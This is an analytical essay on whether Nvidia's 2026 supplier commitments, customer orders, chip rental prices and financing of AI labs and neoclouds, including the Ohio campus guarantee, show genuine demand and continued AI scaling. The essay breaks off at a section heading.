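Nvidia's commitments are stronger evidence that it believes its claims if it can't easily back out of them. In its quarterly filing for July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said that its agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria Nvidia sets. "In certain instances" Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before it places a firm order, though it may have to pay for the change. It also warned investors that it might be unable to reduce its commitments if demand was lower than expected.

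These statements don't conflict, but they leave a wide range of possible losses. The filing doesn't separate the orders Nvidia can still cancel from those it can't, so the $390 billion total is an upper limit on what it has irrevocably promised its suppliers.

Nvidia might also resell parts it didn't need, or use them in a later product. Memory makers and rival chip designers would gladly buy spare memory today, but they would be much less interested if AI spending had just fallen, which is when Nvidia would be trying to sell.

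Nvidia can lose a lot of money on its supply contracts when a market disappears, as it did with the H20, a chip it designed for China. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a license to export the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchases it could not cancel, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). In the following quarter it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million, or 4 percent, of the charge. Nvidia would probably recover more from ordinary memory, because a chip made for one country is unusually hard to sell elsewhere.

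Nvidia also routinely loses smaller amounts. In the first half of fiscal 2027, when demand far exceeded supply, it still set aside $2.1 billion for excess inventory and unneeded purchases, nearly 5 percent of the cost of its goods.

### Whether customers can back out

Nvidia's confidence is based on its customers' orders, which may be less binding than its own promises to suppliers. In annual reports from the 2010s, the company warned that most of its sales were on purchase orders that customers could cancel, change or delay with little notice and no penalty. That was normal in the chip industry. Some of today's agreements cover several quarters and may well be stricter, but Nvidia does not publish their terms.

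A customer can also delay without canceling anything. In the July filing, Nvidia named two reasons why buyers might postpone purchases: they might not have data centers ready for the chips, or they might not be able to raise the money. (Nvidia is helping some customers with both, by investing in them and guaranteeing leases.)

Three direct customers provided 44 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so this doesn't mean that three cloud companies bought nearly half the chips. But if one hyperscaler cut its planned purchases, the lost sales would be hard to replace quickly.

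Shortages make orders harder to interpret, because they encourage buyers to ask for more than they want. In August Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in fiscal 2028, while supply would allow growth of only 70 percent. A cloud company that bought 100 systems this year and wants 170 next year might expect Nvidia to fill 85 percent of each request. It could then ask for 200 and get 170. If every customer did this, Nvidia would see demand double when buyers wanted only 70 percent more.

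So padded requests could in principle account for the whole gap between demand and supply that Nvidia describes, though nothing suggests that they do. Nvidia's forecast of 70 percent, and now 75, is also safer than its customers' forecasts because it is limited by what suppliers can make. Padding would matter more for Huang's remark that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher". A long line of waiting customers reassures investors because another buyer could replace one that dropped out. If much of the line is padding, that part will disappear as soon as chips become easier to get.

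Nvidia can detect some of this. If a lab asks two cloud companies for the same capacity, Nvidia may notice that both orders depend on one customer, and it can check whether a buyer has a building and a power supply. It is less likely to notice when a lab also reserves capacity with one of Nvidia's competitors. OpenAI, for instance, plans to use very large amounts of both Nvidia's and Broadcom's chips. If it needs less than the total, it will have to cut back on one of them.

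Some customers that expected to need chips anyway may also have ordered early to avoid price increases. Nvidia announced in August that increases would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, and it has been honoring old prices on existing orders.

### What people pay to rent a chip

Rental prices are one way to test whether the shortage is real. A cloud company that pads its order may later receive chips it doesn't need, which it will then want to rent out. If many companies did this, the supply of chips for rent would grow and rental prices would fall.

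Rents for Nvidia's chips have been rising. Kress said on the November 2026 call that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, as Observer reported. Rates for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60 percent since its introduction. Hopper chips first shipped in 2022, and one would normally expect the rent on a four-year-old chip to have fallen a long way.

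Higher rental prices for chips are some of the best evidence for Nvidia's account of demand, because renters have no reason to support Nvidia's claims and would rather pay less. A forecast may be inflated, but a company that signs a rental contract at twice the old rate evidently needs the chip.

The figures still came from Nvidia. "Up to twice" describes the most expensive renewals, and Kress could have chosen it over a less impressive average. Outsiders can check her account against the daily indexes of Hopper rental prices that firms such as Silicon Data publish. A fair comparison would need to start well before 2026, because rents fell a great deal between 2023 and 2025 as supply improved.

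Kress also said that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. Meanwhile, the chips that produce them have become more expensive to rent. A chip can earn more at lower token prices if better software lets it produce many more tokens an hour and customers buy them all. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that cloud companies were making more money from the chips than most people had expected, and that nobody knew how long this would last.

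Rents can also change much faster than Nvidia can adjust its supply. They reflect current demand for chips and current supply. Nvidia has committed to parts for chips that will reach data centers in 2027 and 2028 and add to the supply for rent. Today's rents make it unlikely that customers are ordering chips they don't need this year, but they are a much weaker guide to what a chip will earn after Nvidia has sold another $741 billion of products.

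### Nvidia in 2022 and Cisco in 2001

Nvidia has put money behind mistaken forecasts before. During the chip shortage of 2021 it signed long-term agreements with suppliers to secure capacity, and by January 2022 it had promised to buy about $9 billion of supply. In May it forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter to July. Revenue was $6.7 billion, 17 percent lower, because people were buying far fewer gaming chips and shops already had plenty.

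Nvidia took a charge of over $1.2 billion that quarter, mainly for inventory it no longer expected to sell, and another $700 million in the next, largely because of weak data center demand in China. The provisions for the full fiscal year totaled about $2.2 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Nvidia was late to notice when demand fell in 2022, even though it had a direct financial interest in noticing early. Its recent run of cautious guidance is therefore partly due to the boom.

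Cisco's mistake was larger. In 2000 it was the leading maker of equipment that directs internet traffic, and its revenue in the quarter ending in October was 66 percent higher than a year earlier. Parts were scarce and customers were waiting for deliveries, so Cisco stockpiled components and promised to buy more. Its managers could follow orders almost hour by hour on a computer system the company was proud of.

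Some of the orders were duplicates from customers who wanted to be sure of getting something. Many others came from young telecom companies that depended on investors' cash, which soon ran out. In the quarter to April 2001, Cisco's revenue fell 30 percent from the previous quarter, and the company wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory, equal to nearly half of that quarter's revenue.

Cisco's executives backed their forecasts with costly commitments and had excellent information about orders, and they were still wrong. Their commitments showed that they sincerely expected growth, but their hourly reports showed only what customers had ordered, not whether those customers could pay six months later. Nvidia's information about its buyers is probably better, and the hyperscalers that provide over half of its data center revenue are far richer than the telecom startups were. The price of long-distance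 network capacity was already falling steeply in 2000, while Cisco's orders were still growing. In late 2026, by contrast, rents on Nvidia's chips are rising, so its customers do not yet seem to have the surplus that ruined many of Cisco's customers.

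## The view that orders measure demand, not scaling

The skeptic and Nvidia's defenders disagree about whether to believe the company. A third view holds that the answer would reveal little about AI. Even if Nvidia's executives are truthful and its customers take every chip they have ordered, orders show how much computing people want to buy and are weak evidence about whether a larger training run still produces a better model.

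Investors often infer from rising chip orders that scaling continues. This assumes that customers would not order more chips unless extra computing was still making models better. That assumption is easy to doubt, because a cloud company may order chips to run a finished model for more people, to do old work more cheaply or to keep up with a rival, even if next year's model were no better than this year's.

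### What customers do with the chips

Nvidia itself gives such reasons for much of the demand it expects. On the November 2025 call, Kress said that moving the hyperscalers' existing work to Nvidia's chips and to generative AI would contribute roughly half of the company's long-term opportunity (NVIDIA). This work includes ranking search results, choosing advertisements and recommending videos. Kress listed spending by AI labs as a separate source of growth, and she mentioned "scaling compute aggressively to scale intelligence" only when discussing that spending.

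The half that comes from existing work also depends partly on scaling. The Meta advertising model that Huang praised on that call is a large model trained on big clusters, and Meta would have reason to enlarge it if doing so sold more advertising. But even if a larger model predicted clicks better, a larger language model might not reason any better.

The split between training and inference is less clear. On the same call, Schneider cited a figure of roughly 40 percent for inference, an estimate Nvidia had given in 2024, and Huang did not update it. Nvidia's release for the quarter covered by the call quoted Huang as saying that demand for training and inference was "each growing exponentially", which is compatible with almost any split.

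Even with the old figure, one can infer little from total sales. Suppose customers spend $40 of every $100 on chips for inference and $60 on chips for training. If training spending stayed flat and inference spending rose to $140, or 3.5 times as much, Nvidia's sales would double, as they did in the year to October 2026.

Agents could cause an increase of that size, given Huang's August 2026 estimate that each needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model. If 5 percent of requests moved to agents that each used 50 times as much, the computing needed for inference would rise about 3.5 times (0.95 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45). Spending would rise by less because newer chips produce tokens more cheaply, so the shift to agents would have to be larger. But Huang also told analysts he believed that most AI use had become agentic that month (NVIDIA). Nvidia's total sales could therefore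 have looked the same if spending on training had been flat, though none of this shows that it was.

The best recent figures come from a buyer, Anthropic, and show that customers' use did not cause most of the growth in its spending on computing. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of this, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and free use accounted for up to another 7 percent. The outlet estimated that at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Spending on these rose about fivefold in a year, while spending on serving customers rose 2.3 times.

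The 66 percent includes inference, from employees running Claude for their own work, and experiments, many of them small, so it did not all go to larger training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and much less to the final training runs of models it released. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, so its split may not match Nvidia's. Anthropic was also short of computing, so customers might have used much more if it had been available.

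Nvidia may not know precisely how much of its hardware's use goes to training models and how much to running them. Huang calls its system "fungible", meaning that a customer can use the same machine for both, and Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool. Nvidia's results divide data center revenue by type of customer. In the latest quarter, sales to hyperscalers were 71 percent higher than a year earlier and sales to everyone else were 195 percent higher, Tom's Hardware reported. Both groups include companies that train models or rent chips to those that do, so the difference in growth is little help in estimating the split between training and running models.

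### When cheaper AI sells more chips

On the November 2026 call, Kress said that token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May, which had stimulated use and demand for computing, according to IT Masters Mag's Spanish-language report *Nvidia Q3 2027*. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. The argument is sound if use rises more than proportionally as the price falls.

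Suppose an AI service charges $10 per million tokens, sells 100 billion tokens a month and needs 100 chips to produce them. Its customers pay $1 million a month. If the price then falls 60 percent, to $4, customers would have to use 2.5 times as many tokens to spend as much as before. The effect on chip sales depends on how much use rises and why the price fell.

| Use after the price cut | Customers' monthly spending | Chips needed if each produces 2.5 times as many tokens | Chips needed if the service only cut its profit margin |
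|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | $0.6 million | 60 | 150 |
| 2.5 times as much | $1.0 million | 100 | 250 |
| 4 times as much | $1.6 million | 160 | 400 |

If the price fell because chips or models became more efficient, the service needs more chips only when use rises more than 2.5 times. If the provider accepted a lower margin instead, any increase in use requires more chips. AI companies have some room to lower their margins. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers. To check Kress's claim, an investor would need to know how much use had risen and how much of the price cut came from efficiency.

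There is some evidence that demand responds strongly to price. *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that token prices have fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, while total spending on tokens roughly doubled in a year. It also quotes the investor Louis Navellier, who said users reportedly had to limit their use because of high costs. He was explaining why investors might worry, but people who ration AI because of its cost would probably use more if it were cheaper.

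Models also became much better over those years, so customers may have bought more because of quality as well as price. Demand may not always respond this strongly to falling prices. Internet traffic, for example, kept growing quickly after 2000, but not quickly enough to make up for lower prices, and many network owners went bankrupt. In mid-2026, Silicon Data's index of token spending fell almost 20 percent from its May high. The Los Angeles Times said the drop could reflect lower list prices, a switch to cheaper models or buyers who were less willing to pay.

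The argument about cheap tokens is also hard to reconcile with the one about agents. Suppose customers use four times as many tokens when the price falls 60 percent. If they responded just as strongly to a 15-fold rise in the cost of each task, they would do about one-sixtieth as many tasks and spend about a quarter as much in total. Nvidia can be right about both only if people value what an agent does far more than a quick answer.

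Demand is therefore some evidence about scaling. Customers who keep paying for agents that use 15 times as much computing presumably find the results worth the price. That is decent evidence for what Nvidia calls test-time and agentic scaling, which add computing when a model is used, although some of an agent's value comes from its access to tools and from the human work it saves. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining.

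### Could bad news about scaling lower the forecast?

Each of Nvidia's arguments about demand can be checked in principle, but when people combine them, every finding counts as good for sales. If pretraining works, labs build larger clusters. If it stalls, they spend the money on post-training and longer reasoning, as Huang suggested in November 2024. A model that needs more computing for each answer sells more chips, and one that needs less attracts more users, as Nvidia's supporters argued after DeepSeek released R1. Huang told analysts in August 2026 that he was "delighted by any model succeeding". If Nvidia would have made the same forecast after any of these findings, the forecast isn't evidence for any of them.

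A shortage of chips makes the forecast even less sensitive to whether scaling continues. If this year's sales are set at 100, customers' forecasts in August came to 200 for next year, and Nvidia expected to have enough supply for 170. Suppose that 30 percent of the forecast demand was for training larger models, and that labs disappointed with scaling canceled half of that. Demand would fall by 30, to 170. As long as other customers took the chips those labs no longer wanted, Nvidia could still sell everything it expected to make and would have no reason to change its forecast.

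The forecast responds to some kinds of bad news. Nvidia left Chinese data centers' purchases of its processors out of its outlook because of uncertainty about export controls, and it cut its margin forecast when memory prices rose. A bad enough finding about AI would presumably lower its sales forecast too. Labs would have little reason to keep expanding if they learned that neither larger training runs nor longer reasoning improved their models, and if cheaper tokens no longer brought in much new use. But Nvidia's executives did not name any such finding on the calls of November 2025 and August 2026, so investors don't know how bad the news would have to be for Nvidia to lower its forecast.

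Nvidia's sales forecast can be checked against its actual sales, but the claim that sales will grow *because scaling continues* is much harder to test. Nvidia could make it easier to test by saying in advance how much better it expects the next models to be and how far it would cut its forecast if they fell short.

### Would customers keep paying if models stopped improving?

Nvidia's defenders can reply that demand depends partly on progress. Cloud companies and labs have bought one expensive generation of chips after another, and they would surely have stopped if models had stopped improving. AI agents were not much use to most people a few years ago, and they became useful because their models improved.

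The reply is right about the past. Growing demand for agents is good evidence that models have improved, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs rather than better methods, or that the next run will bring as much. Demand could keep growing for years after progress stopped, as people found new uses for existing models.

A customer can also have good reasons to buy new chips to run an old model. Kress said in August that Vera Rubin produces tokens at one thirty-fifth the cost of the previous system. Even if the new system did only three times as much work per megawatt, rather than the 30 times Nvidia claims, a cloud company with a fixed supply of electricity could serve three times as many tokens by replacing its chips. It would want to do this whenever customers were waiting, whether or not anyone had trained a better model.

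The labs' spending is stronger support for the reply, because the labs can see loss curves that outsiders can't. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it must have ordered much of the computing it used in early 2026. Bloomberg's plateau report, which named Anthropic as one of the labs having trouble, came out during that period. Anthropic evidently still thought much more computing for research was worth buying.

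A lab may want more computing for reinforcement learning or for testing new ideas, and competition gives it another reason to buy. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A lab in that position might pay a very high price for a small gain, because falling behind would be worse. Its orders would then be evidence that it expects some improvement from more computing, but not of how much.

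Demand that doesn't depend on better models should also run out eventually. A company can move its search engine from ordinary processors to Nvidia's chips only once, and after that it mostly buys replacements. If orders were still growing at this rate several years from now, they would be harder to explain without continued progress in AI. That argument is not yet very strong, because Kress still described these transitions as in the "early innings" in November 2025.

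### Orders that would tell the difference

More detailed order data could help to show whether customers are buying chips to use the models they have or to train larger ones.

| Evidence | If customers mainly want to use existing models | If customers mainly want to train larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labs' computing that serves customers | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Size of the largest connected clusters | Grows slowly, while many smaller sites open | Grows greatly with each generation of models |
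| Sales of chips that are useful only for inference | Take a growing share | Stay small |
| A lab's next order after a large training run | Depends mostly on how many users are waiting | Grows after a good result and shrinks after a poor one |

Anthropic's figures fit the right-hand column of the first row, subject to the reservations above about what counts as research. Cluster size is informative because a large pretraining run needs many chips with very fast connections between them, while a company can serve users from many separate sites. It is less informative for reinforcement learning, because models spend much of that training generating answers, and some of that work can happen at other sites.

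Nvidia recently began selling a product that would help with the third comparison, the Groq 3 LPX system. It is specialized for producing tokens very quickly, so orders for it would show demand for inference. But Huang expects the vast majority of data centers to use only the general-purpose Vera Rubin system, so Groq sales could stay small even if inference grew enormously.

A lab's orders after a training run would be the most useful evidence, since they would show what people who had seen the results decided to do next. To use this evidence, an investor would need to know when the run finished, how the model compared with its developers' predictions, and when the lab placed its next order, but labs keep most of this private.

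Rents on older chips provide partial evidence of what buyers use chips for. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents rose during 2026 even for the six-year-old A100, which few developers would choose to train a leading model. Rents for the H200 rose 160 percent, compared with 35 percent for the H100, which has essentially the same processor but less memory. Extra memory is especially useful for running large models on long inputs, so the gap is consistent with a shortage of chips for inference.

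Training could also have caused that shortage. If labs took most of the newest chips for larger training runs, companies that only wanted to run models would have to compete for older chips, and the rent on those would rise.

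## How much of the demand Nvidia finances

Customers' orders for Nvidia's chips are independent evidence of demand only if they pay with money that Nvidia did not supply or guarantee. If a supplier invests $1 billion in a customer, and the customer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $1 billion of revenue, but nobody else has decided that the chips were worth the price. Critics call this circular financing, and also use the term when a supplier guarantees a customer's debts.

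Nvidia supports its customers in four main ways.

| Kind of support | Size | Who receives it | When it costs Nvidia money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI labs | Nearly $50 billion by August 2026 | The labs | Immediately |
| Guarantees | At most $118 billion | Data center owners and their lenders | If a tenant defaults |
| Revenue agreements | $32 billion | Neoclouds and their lenders | If other customers rent too little |
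| Slower payment | 64 days of sales outstanding in October 2026, up from 45 in April | Customers with good credit | While it waits to be paid |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading, because Nvidia has already paid for the shares but may never pay anything on the guarantees. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), Nvidia would owe money on the guarantees only if partners defaulted and certain other conditions were met.

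### Shares in the labs

When Nvidia buys new shares in a lab, the lab spends much of the cash on computing, and part of that spending returns to Nvidia, usually through a cloud company. This amount is fairly small compared with Nvidia's sales. If labs spend 70 percent of the cash on computing and Nvidia collects two-thirds of that, as its executives' figures imply, $50 billion of investment would produce about $23 billion of revenue, or between 5 and 6 percent of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2027 alone. The true amount is probably lower, because labs also use other companies' chips.

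The labs also have other investors. In the six months to July 2026, NVIDIA spent $42.4 billion on shares in companies of all kinds, about a tenth of what venture capitalists put into AI companies in roughly the same period. But an investment can support more purchases than it pays for directly, since a lab with more capital can borrow more and sign longer leases.

Kress told investors on Nvidia's August call that the nearly $50 billion was a "small fraction" of the free cash flow the company expected over the same period. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. Nvidia's share purchases in those six months equaled about 61 percent of its free cash flow, so her description is accurate only if she was counting a much longer period.

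### Minimum revenue for neoclouds

A neocloud that wants to build a data center usually has to borrow, and lenders want a customer's promise to rent the capacity for years. Many neoclouds would rather rent to several smaller customers, who don't make such promises. Nvidia therefore agrees to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it. The lender provides the money, the neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia also receives a share of any rent above the guaranteed minimum, an arrangement in which Kress said Nvidia gets "paid twice."

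Suppose Nvidia guarantees a neocloud $60 million of revenue a year from a data center. If other customers pay $150 million, Nvidia owes nothing and takes a share of the extra $90 million. If they pay only $20 million, Nvidia owes $40 million and can use the idle chips for its own research. The neocloud can also stop serving Nvidia whenever someone else offers a better price, according to the July filing, so Nvidia is in effect the customer of last resort.

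These agreements fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* reported. The commitments shrink as other customers take up capacity, so the fall could reflect healthy demand, but it could also reflect changes to the agreements. Nvidia has separately signed about $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to hand over to other companies. If no one takes them over, Nvidia will have to pay the rent for around 15 years.

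### Slower payment

Days sales outstanding measures how long customers take to pay a company. In July 2026 customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or 60 days of revenue, up from 45 days in April. By October they owed 64 days of revenue. If customers had kept paying as fast as they did in April, they would have owed Nvidia about $24 billion less at the end of October.

Nvidia attributed the July increase to longer payment terms for large purchases spread over several quarters. It gives some investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider fairly safe borrowers, between 90 days and a year to pay. These terms amount to short loans. They probably have little effect on total demand, because such customers can borrow elsewhere, though the customers may place large orders a little sooner.

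### The Ohio campus

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for PORTS-Pike, a data center campus in Ohio. The main companies own parts of one another.

| Company | Part in the project | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and operates the data centers | SoftBank owns most of it |
| OpenAI | Leases the data centers for 20 years | Invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026 |
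| Nvidia | Guarantees the leases and supplies nearly all the computing equipment | Is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and also owns shares in OpenAI |

In its own announcement, Nvidia calls itself the exclusive provider of computing there (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy announced OpenAI's investment (SB Energy, 2026) and also said it would become a major customer of OpenAI.

OpenAI still needs chips for the buildings. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reported that Nvidia planned to sell OpenAI hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips for the first phase and had discussed financing the purchases. That financing could reach $350 billion over the life of the project, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

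SB Energy will complete this part of the campus in nine stages. Each Nvidia guarantee generally begins when OpenAI's lease on a finished stage starts, so the guarantees do not cover buildings under construction. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to begin in fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. If OpenAI then stopped paying, SB Energy would look for another tenant at the same rent. If it found none, it would try to sell the site, and Nvidia would make up the difference between the proceeds and a guaranteed minimum value.

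Nvidia could also take over the lease itself (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays SB Energy, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent, and ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI fails while other companies still want computing, a new tenant could replace it at little cost to Nvidia. The distinction matters much less if overall demand for AI computing falls, because a data center is worth roughly what tenants will pay to use it, so its value would fall just when OpenAI was struggling to pay. Nvidia's filing also describes the guarantees as covering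 "defined portions of lease and power payments".

The $105 billion looks less alarming when compared with the revenue Nvidia expects from the campus. Nvidia expects each generation of chips there to bring in between $150 billion and $200 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5 percent, that would be a gross profit of between $109 billion and $145 billion. So if OpenAI paid for one full generation of chips and then defaulted, Nvidia could pay the entire $105 billion and have between $4 billion and $40 billion of that gross profit left, before its other costs.

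Nvidia would probably pay much less. If there were a 20 percent chance that OpenAI defaults, and a new tenant or buyer then covered 60 percent of the guaranteed amount, Nvidia's expected cost would be about $8.4 billion, even if its exposure never declined. These figures are only illustrative, but Nvidia could find the deal attractive even if it were quite unsure of OpenAI's future.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI pays for the chips in cash and that Nvidia could not have sold them to someone else. If Nvidia lent OpenAI the money, a default could cost Nvidia both the guarantee and the unpaid loans, and much of the profit it had reported would disappear. The outcome of the chip-financing talks therefore matters at least as much as the guarantee.

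The campus has little to do with Nvidia's current sales. Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth covers the year to January 2028, and OpenAI's first lease is due to start after that. Some chips may ship a few months before a building opens, but most of the revenue would come later. Most of the $118 billion of guarantees therefore doesn't explain today's orders, because it backs a project that doesn't need chips yet.

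### A quarter of next year's business

Kress said on the August call that labs Nvidia expected to support with its balance sheet would contribute roughly a quarter of its business in the next year. If fiscal 2028 revenue reaches $741 billion, as the November forecast implies, a quarter would be about $185 billion.

Not all of that is circular. Kress was counting demand from the labs Nvidia supports, which also pay for some computing without its help. For example, she said that Nvidia would support the credit of one unnamed lab for nearly 2 gigawatts, and that the lab had secured substantial Nvidia capacity independently. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the supported part could bring in nearly $80 billion, though perhaps not all in one year. The labs also have paying customers and other investors, and without Nvidia's help they might have bought the same chips later or at a higher interest rate.

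But some of the demand does depend on Nvidia's financing. Nvidia would have had less reason to take the risk if the labs could easily have found the money elsewhere.

By a rough estimate, one-eighth to one-third of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue depends on its support. The share is about one-eighth if a third of the supported labs' purchases need that support (about 8 percent of revenue) and neoclouds buy a dollar of Nvidia's products for each of the $32 billion it has promised them (another 4 percent). It is about a third if all the labs' purchases need support and neoclouds buy two dollars of products for each dollar promised. The upper figure is probably too high, because it puts all the neoclouds' purchases into one year and counts a lab twice if it rents from a supported neocloud.

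In August, customers forecast that their demand would double. Without an eighth of that demand, growth would still be 75 percent, slightly more than Nvidia could then supply. Without a third of it, growth would be only 33 percent. Nvidia's support could therefore account for a large part of the expected growth, but probably not for most of the sales.

This assumes that the other customers would keep their plans. Kress said they would be investment-grade companies or customers "backed by one". The clearest examples are the hyperscalers, which buy mainly with their own profits and borrowing and so have good reason to consider whether they need the chips.

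Yet some hyperscalers' plans depend on the same labs. Microsoft, for example, buys Nvidia chips partly to serve OpenAI. It uses its own money, but it relies on OpenAI to keep paying for the computing, and OpenAI depends partly on its investors to do so. If Nvidia and others stopped supporting the labs, some of the orders that Kress counted in the other three-quarters would probably shrink too.

"Backed by one" is also a broad phrase. A neocloud might qualify because Microsoft has signed a long contract to use its data center, which would be fairly independent evidence of demand. But Nvidia is itself an investment-grade company, so the phrase, read literally, could include a neocloud whose loans depend on Nvidia's promise of minimum revenue. Kress may not have meant to count such customers, but she gave no breakdown.

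Nvidia's argument that its customer base is becoming more diverse has the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Kress responded to talk of an AI bubble partly by pointing to growth among customers other than the hyperscalers, who she expected would provide roughly half of the data center business. Having more customers makes Nvidia less dependent on a few cloud companies' budgets, but the newer customers are more likely to need its help with financing.

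Tunguz wrote that neoclouds had contributed most of the growth in data center revenue in the July quarter. Nvidia groups neoclouds with industrial firms and other enterprises, and that group provided about 59 percent of the increase over the previous quarter. In the October quarter, the most recent, about 61 percent of the increase came from hyperscalers, the customers least likely to need Nvidia's money.

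### Would outside lenders catch a bad deal?

Critics say that Nvidia's investments inflate demand for AI computing. A lab that raises money from Nvidia can promise to rent more chips, a cloud company can use that promise to borrow, and Nvidia can then cite the resulting order as proof of demand. Each company may be acting sensibly, but several rely on Nvidia's confidence. The orders, the loans and the value of Nvidia's shares could all fall together if investors lost faith in the labs.

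Kress said in August that she knew some people would call the arrangements circular, and gave two main reasons for thinking the risk was limited. The first was that in the neocloud agreements, "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits". The second was that if one customer fails, another can use its chips.

Outside lenders' involvement is evidence of demand for computing, since they lose money if they misjudge a borrower. But they also take Nvidia's guarantee into account when they assess a deal. Suppose a lender provides $100 million for a data center and Nvidia's promised payments would be enough to repay $60 million. The lender then relies on the neocloud's other customers for only $40 million and on Nvidia for the rest. A loan with no support from Nvidia would be much better evidence of demand.

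The same applies to the platforms Nvidia announced in August with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms, which are meant to raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Those investors' decisions will be a valuable check on Nvidia's optimism if the investors bear most of the possible losses, but a much weaker one if Nvidia ends up promising to cover those losses.

Kress's point about reusing chips is persuasive if only one lab fails. Chips are scarce and their rental prices have been rising, so other companies would probably take the failed lab's capacity. Her point is less persuasive if the lab fails because AI in general is earning less than people expected, since other customers would then be cutting back too.

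Lenders already consider neoclouds quite risky. NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'* reported in November 2026 that shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud that Nvidia has backed, had fallen more than 70 percent from their peak and that its bonds were trading at distressed prices. Investors were worried about how much neoclouds had borrowed. CoreWeave may still have plenty of customers, but its bond prices suggest that lenders doubt its debts are safe, despite Nvidia's backing.

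### What Nvidia could lose

When Nvidia helps finance a customer's orders, those orders are weaker evidence of demand, but Nvidia also has more to lose if demand falls. A skeptic who dismisses the orders because of the financing has to explain why Nvidia would take that risk if its executives expected the customer to fail.

Nvidia's risk may be smaller than it looks. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on Nvidia's chips, which cost about $275 million to make. If nobody else wanted the chips, Nvidia has in effect exchanged $275 million of goods for shares priced at $1 billion, and it can make money even if the shares later lose 70 percent of their value. But if another customer would have paid $1 billion in cash for the same chips, Nvidia has given up the full $1 billion to own the shares.

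Investing in customers is a fairly costly signal during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell this year's chips without it, but during a glut the same investment costs Nvidia much less and makes its sales look healthier than they are. Nvidia was clearly short of chips in 2026, and Kress expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028. But the Ohio campus is due to open after that date, when Nvidia may need the customers more.

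Some of Nvidia's reasons for financing labs have little to do with its view of AI progress. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips, and asked how Nvidia balanced this against its investments in them. Huang said he had "100% confidence" that they would use Nvidia for much of their computing for a long time. The Ohio agreement secures nearly all of the site's computing business for Nvidia, which may have offered such a large guarantee partly to keep competitors out.

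According to Hindustan Times, Nvidia had originally planned to guarantee the whole campus, which could have meant about $250 billion. Its shares fell 5 percent in late July after reports of the talks, and the companies reduced the guarantee. Nvidia's executives apparently had more confidence in the project than some of its shareholders did, which is some evidence that they believed their own claims about long-term demand.

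The risks also tend to occur together. If demand for computing falls, neoclouds will call on Nvidia's revenue guarantees, tenants will be more likely to default, and the labs' shares will lose value. Nvidia will still owe its suppliers for parts. Because its obligations will be largest when its sales are weakest, looking at each agreement separately understates how much it could lose.

So far Nvidia has made money on its investments. In the first half of fiscal 2027 it recorded $23.7 billion of net gains on shares, most of them unrealized. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), its holdings in other companies were worth $109.7 billion by the end of October. That was about three times their value in January.

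The October-quarter results, published in November, were less encouraging. They included an impairment (a write-down of an asset that has lost value), and gains on shares also seem to have shrunk. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion and its operating income was $77.5 billion. At the tax rate Nvidia had forecast, those figures imply at most about $2 billion of other income, compared with $7.8 billion in the previous quarter. One weak quarter doesn't make the investments a mistake, but Nvidia can't count on paper gains to offset losses elsewhere.

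### Kress's review

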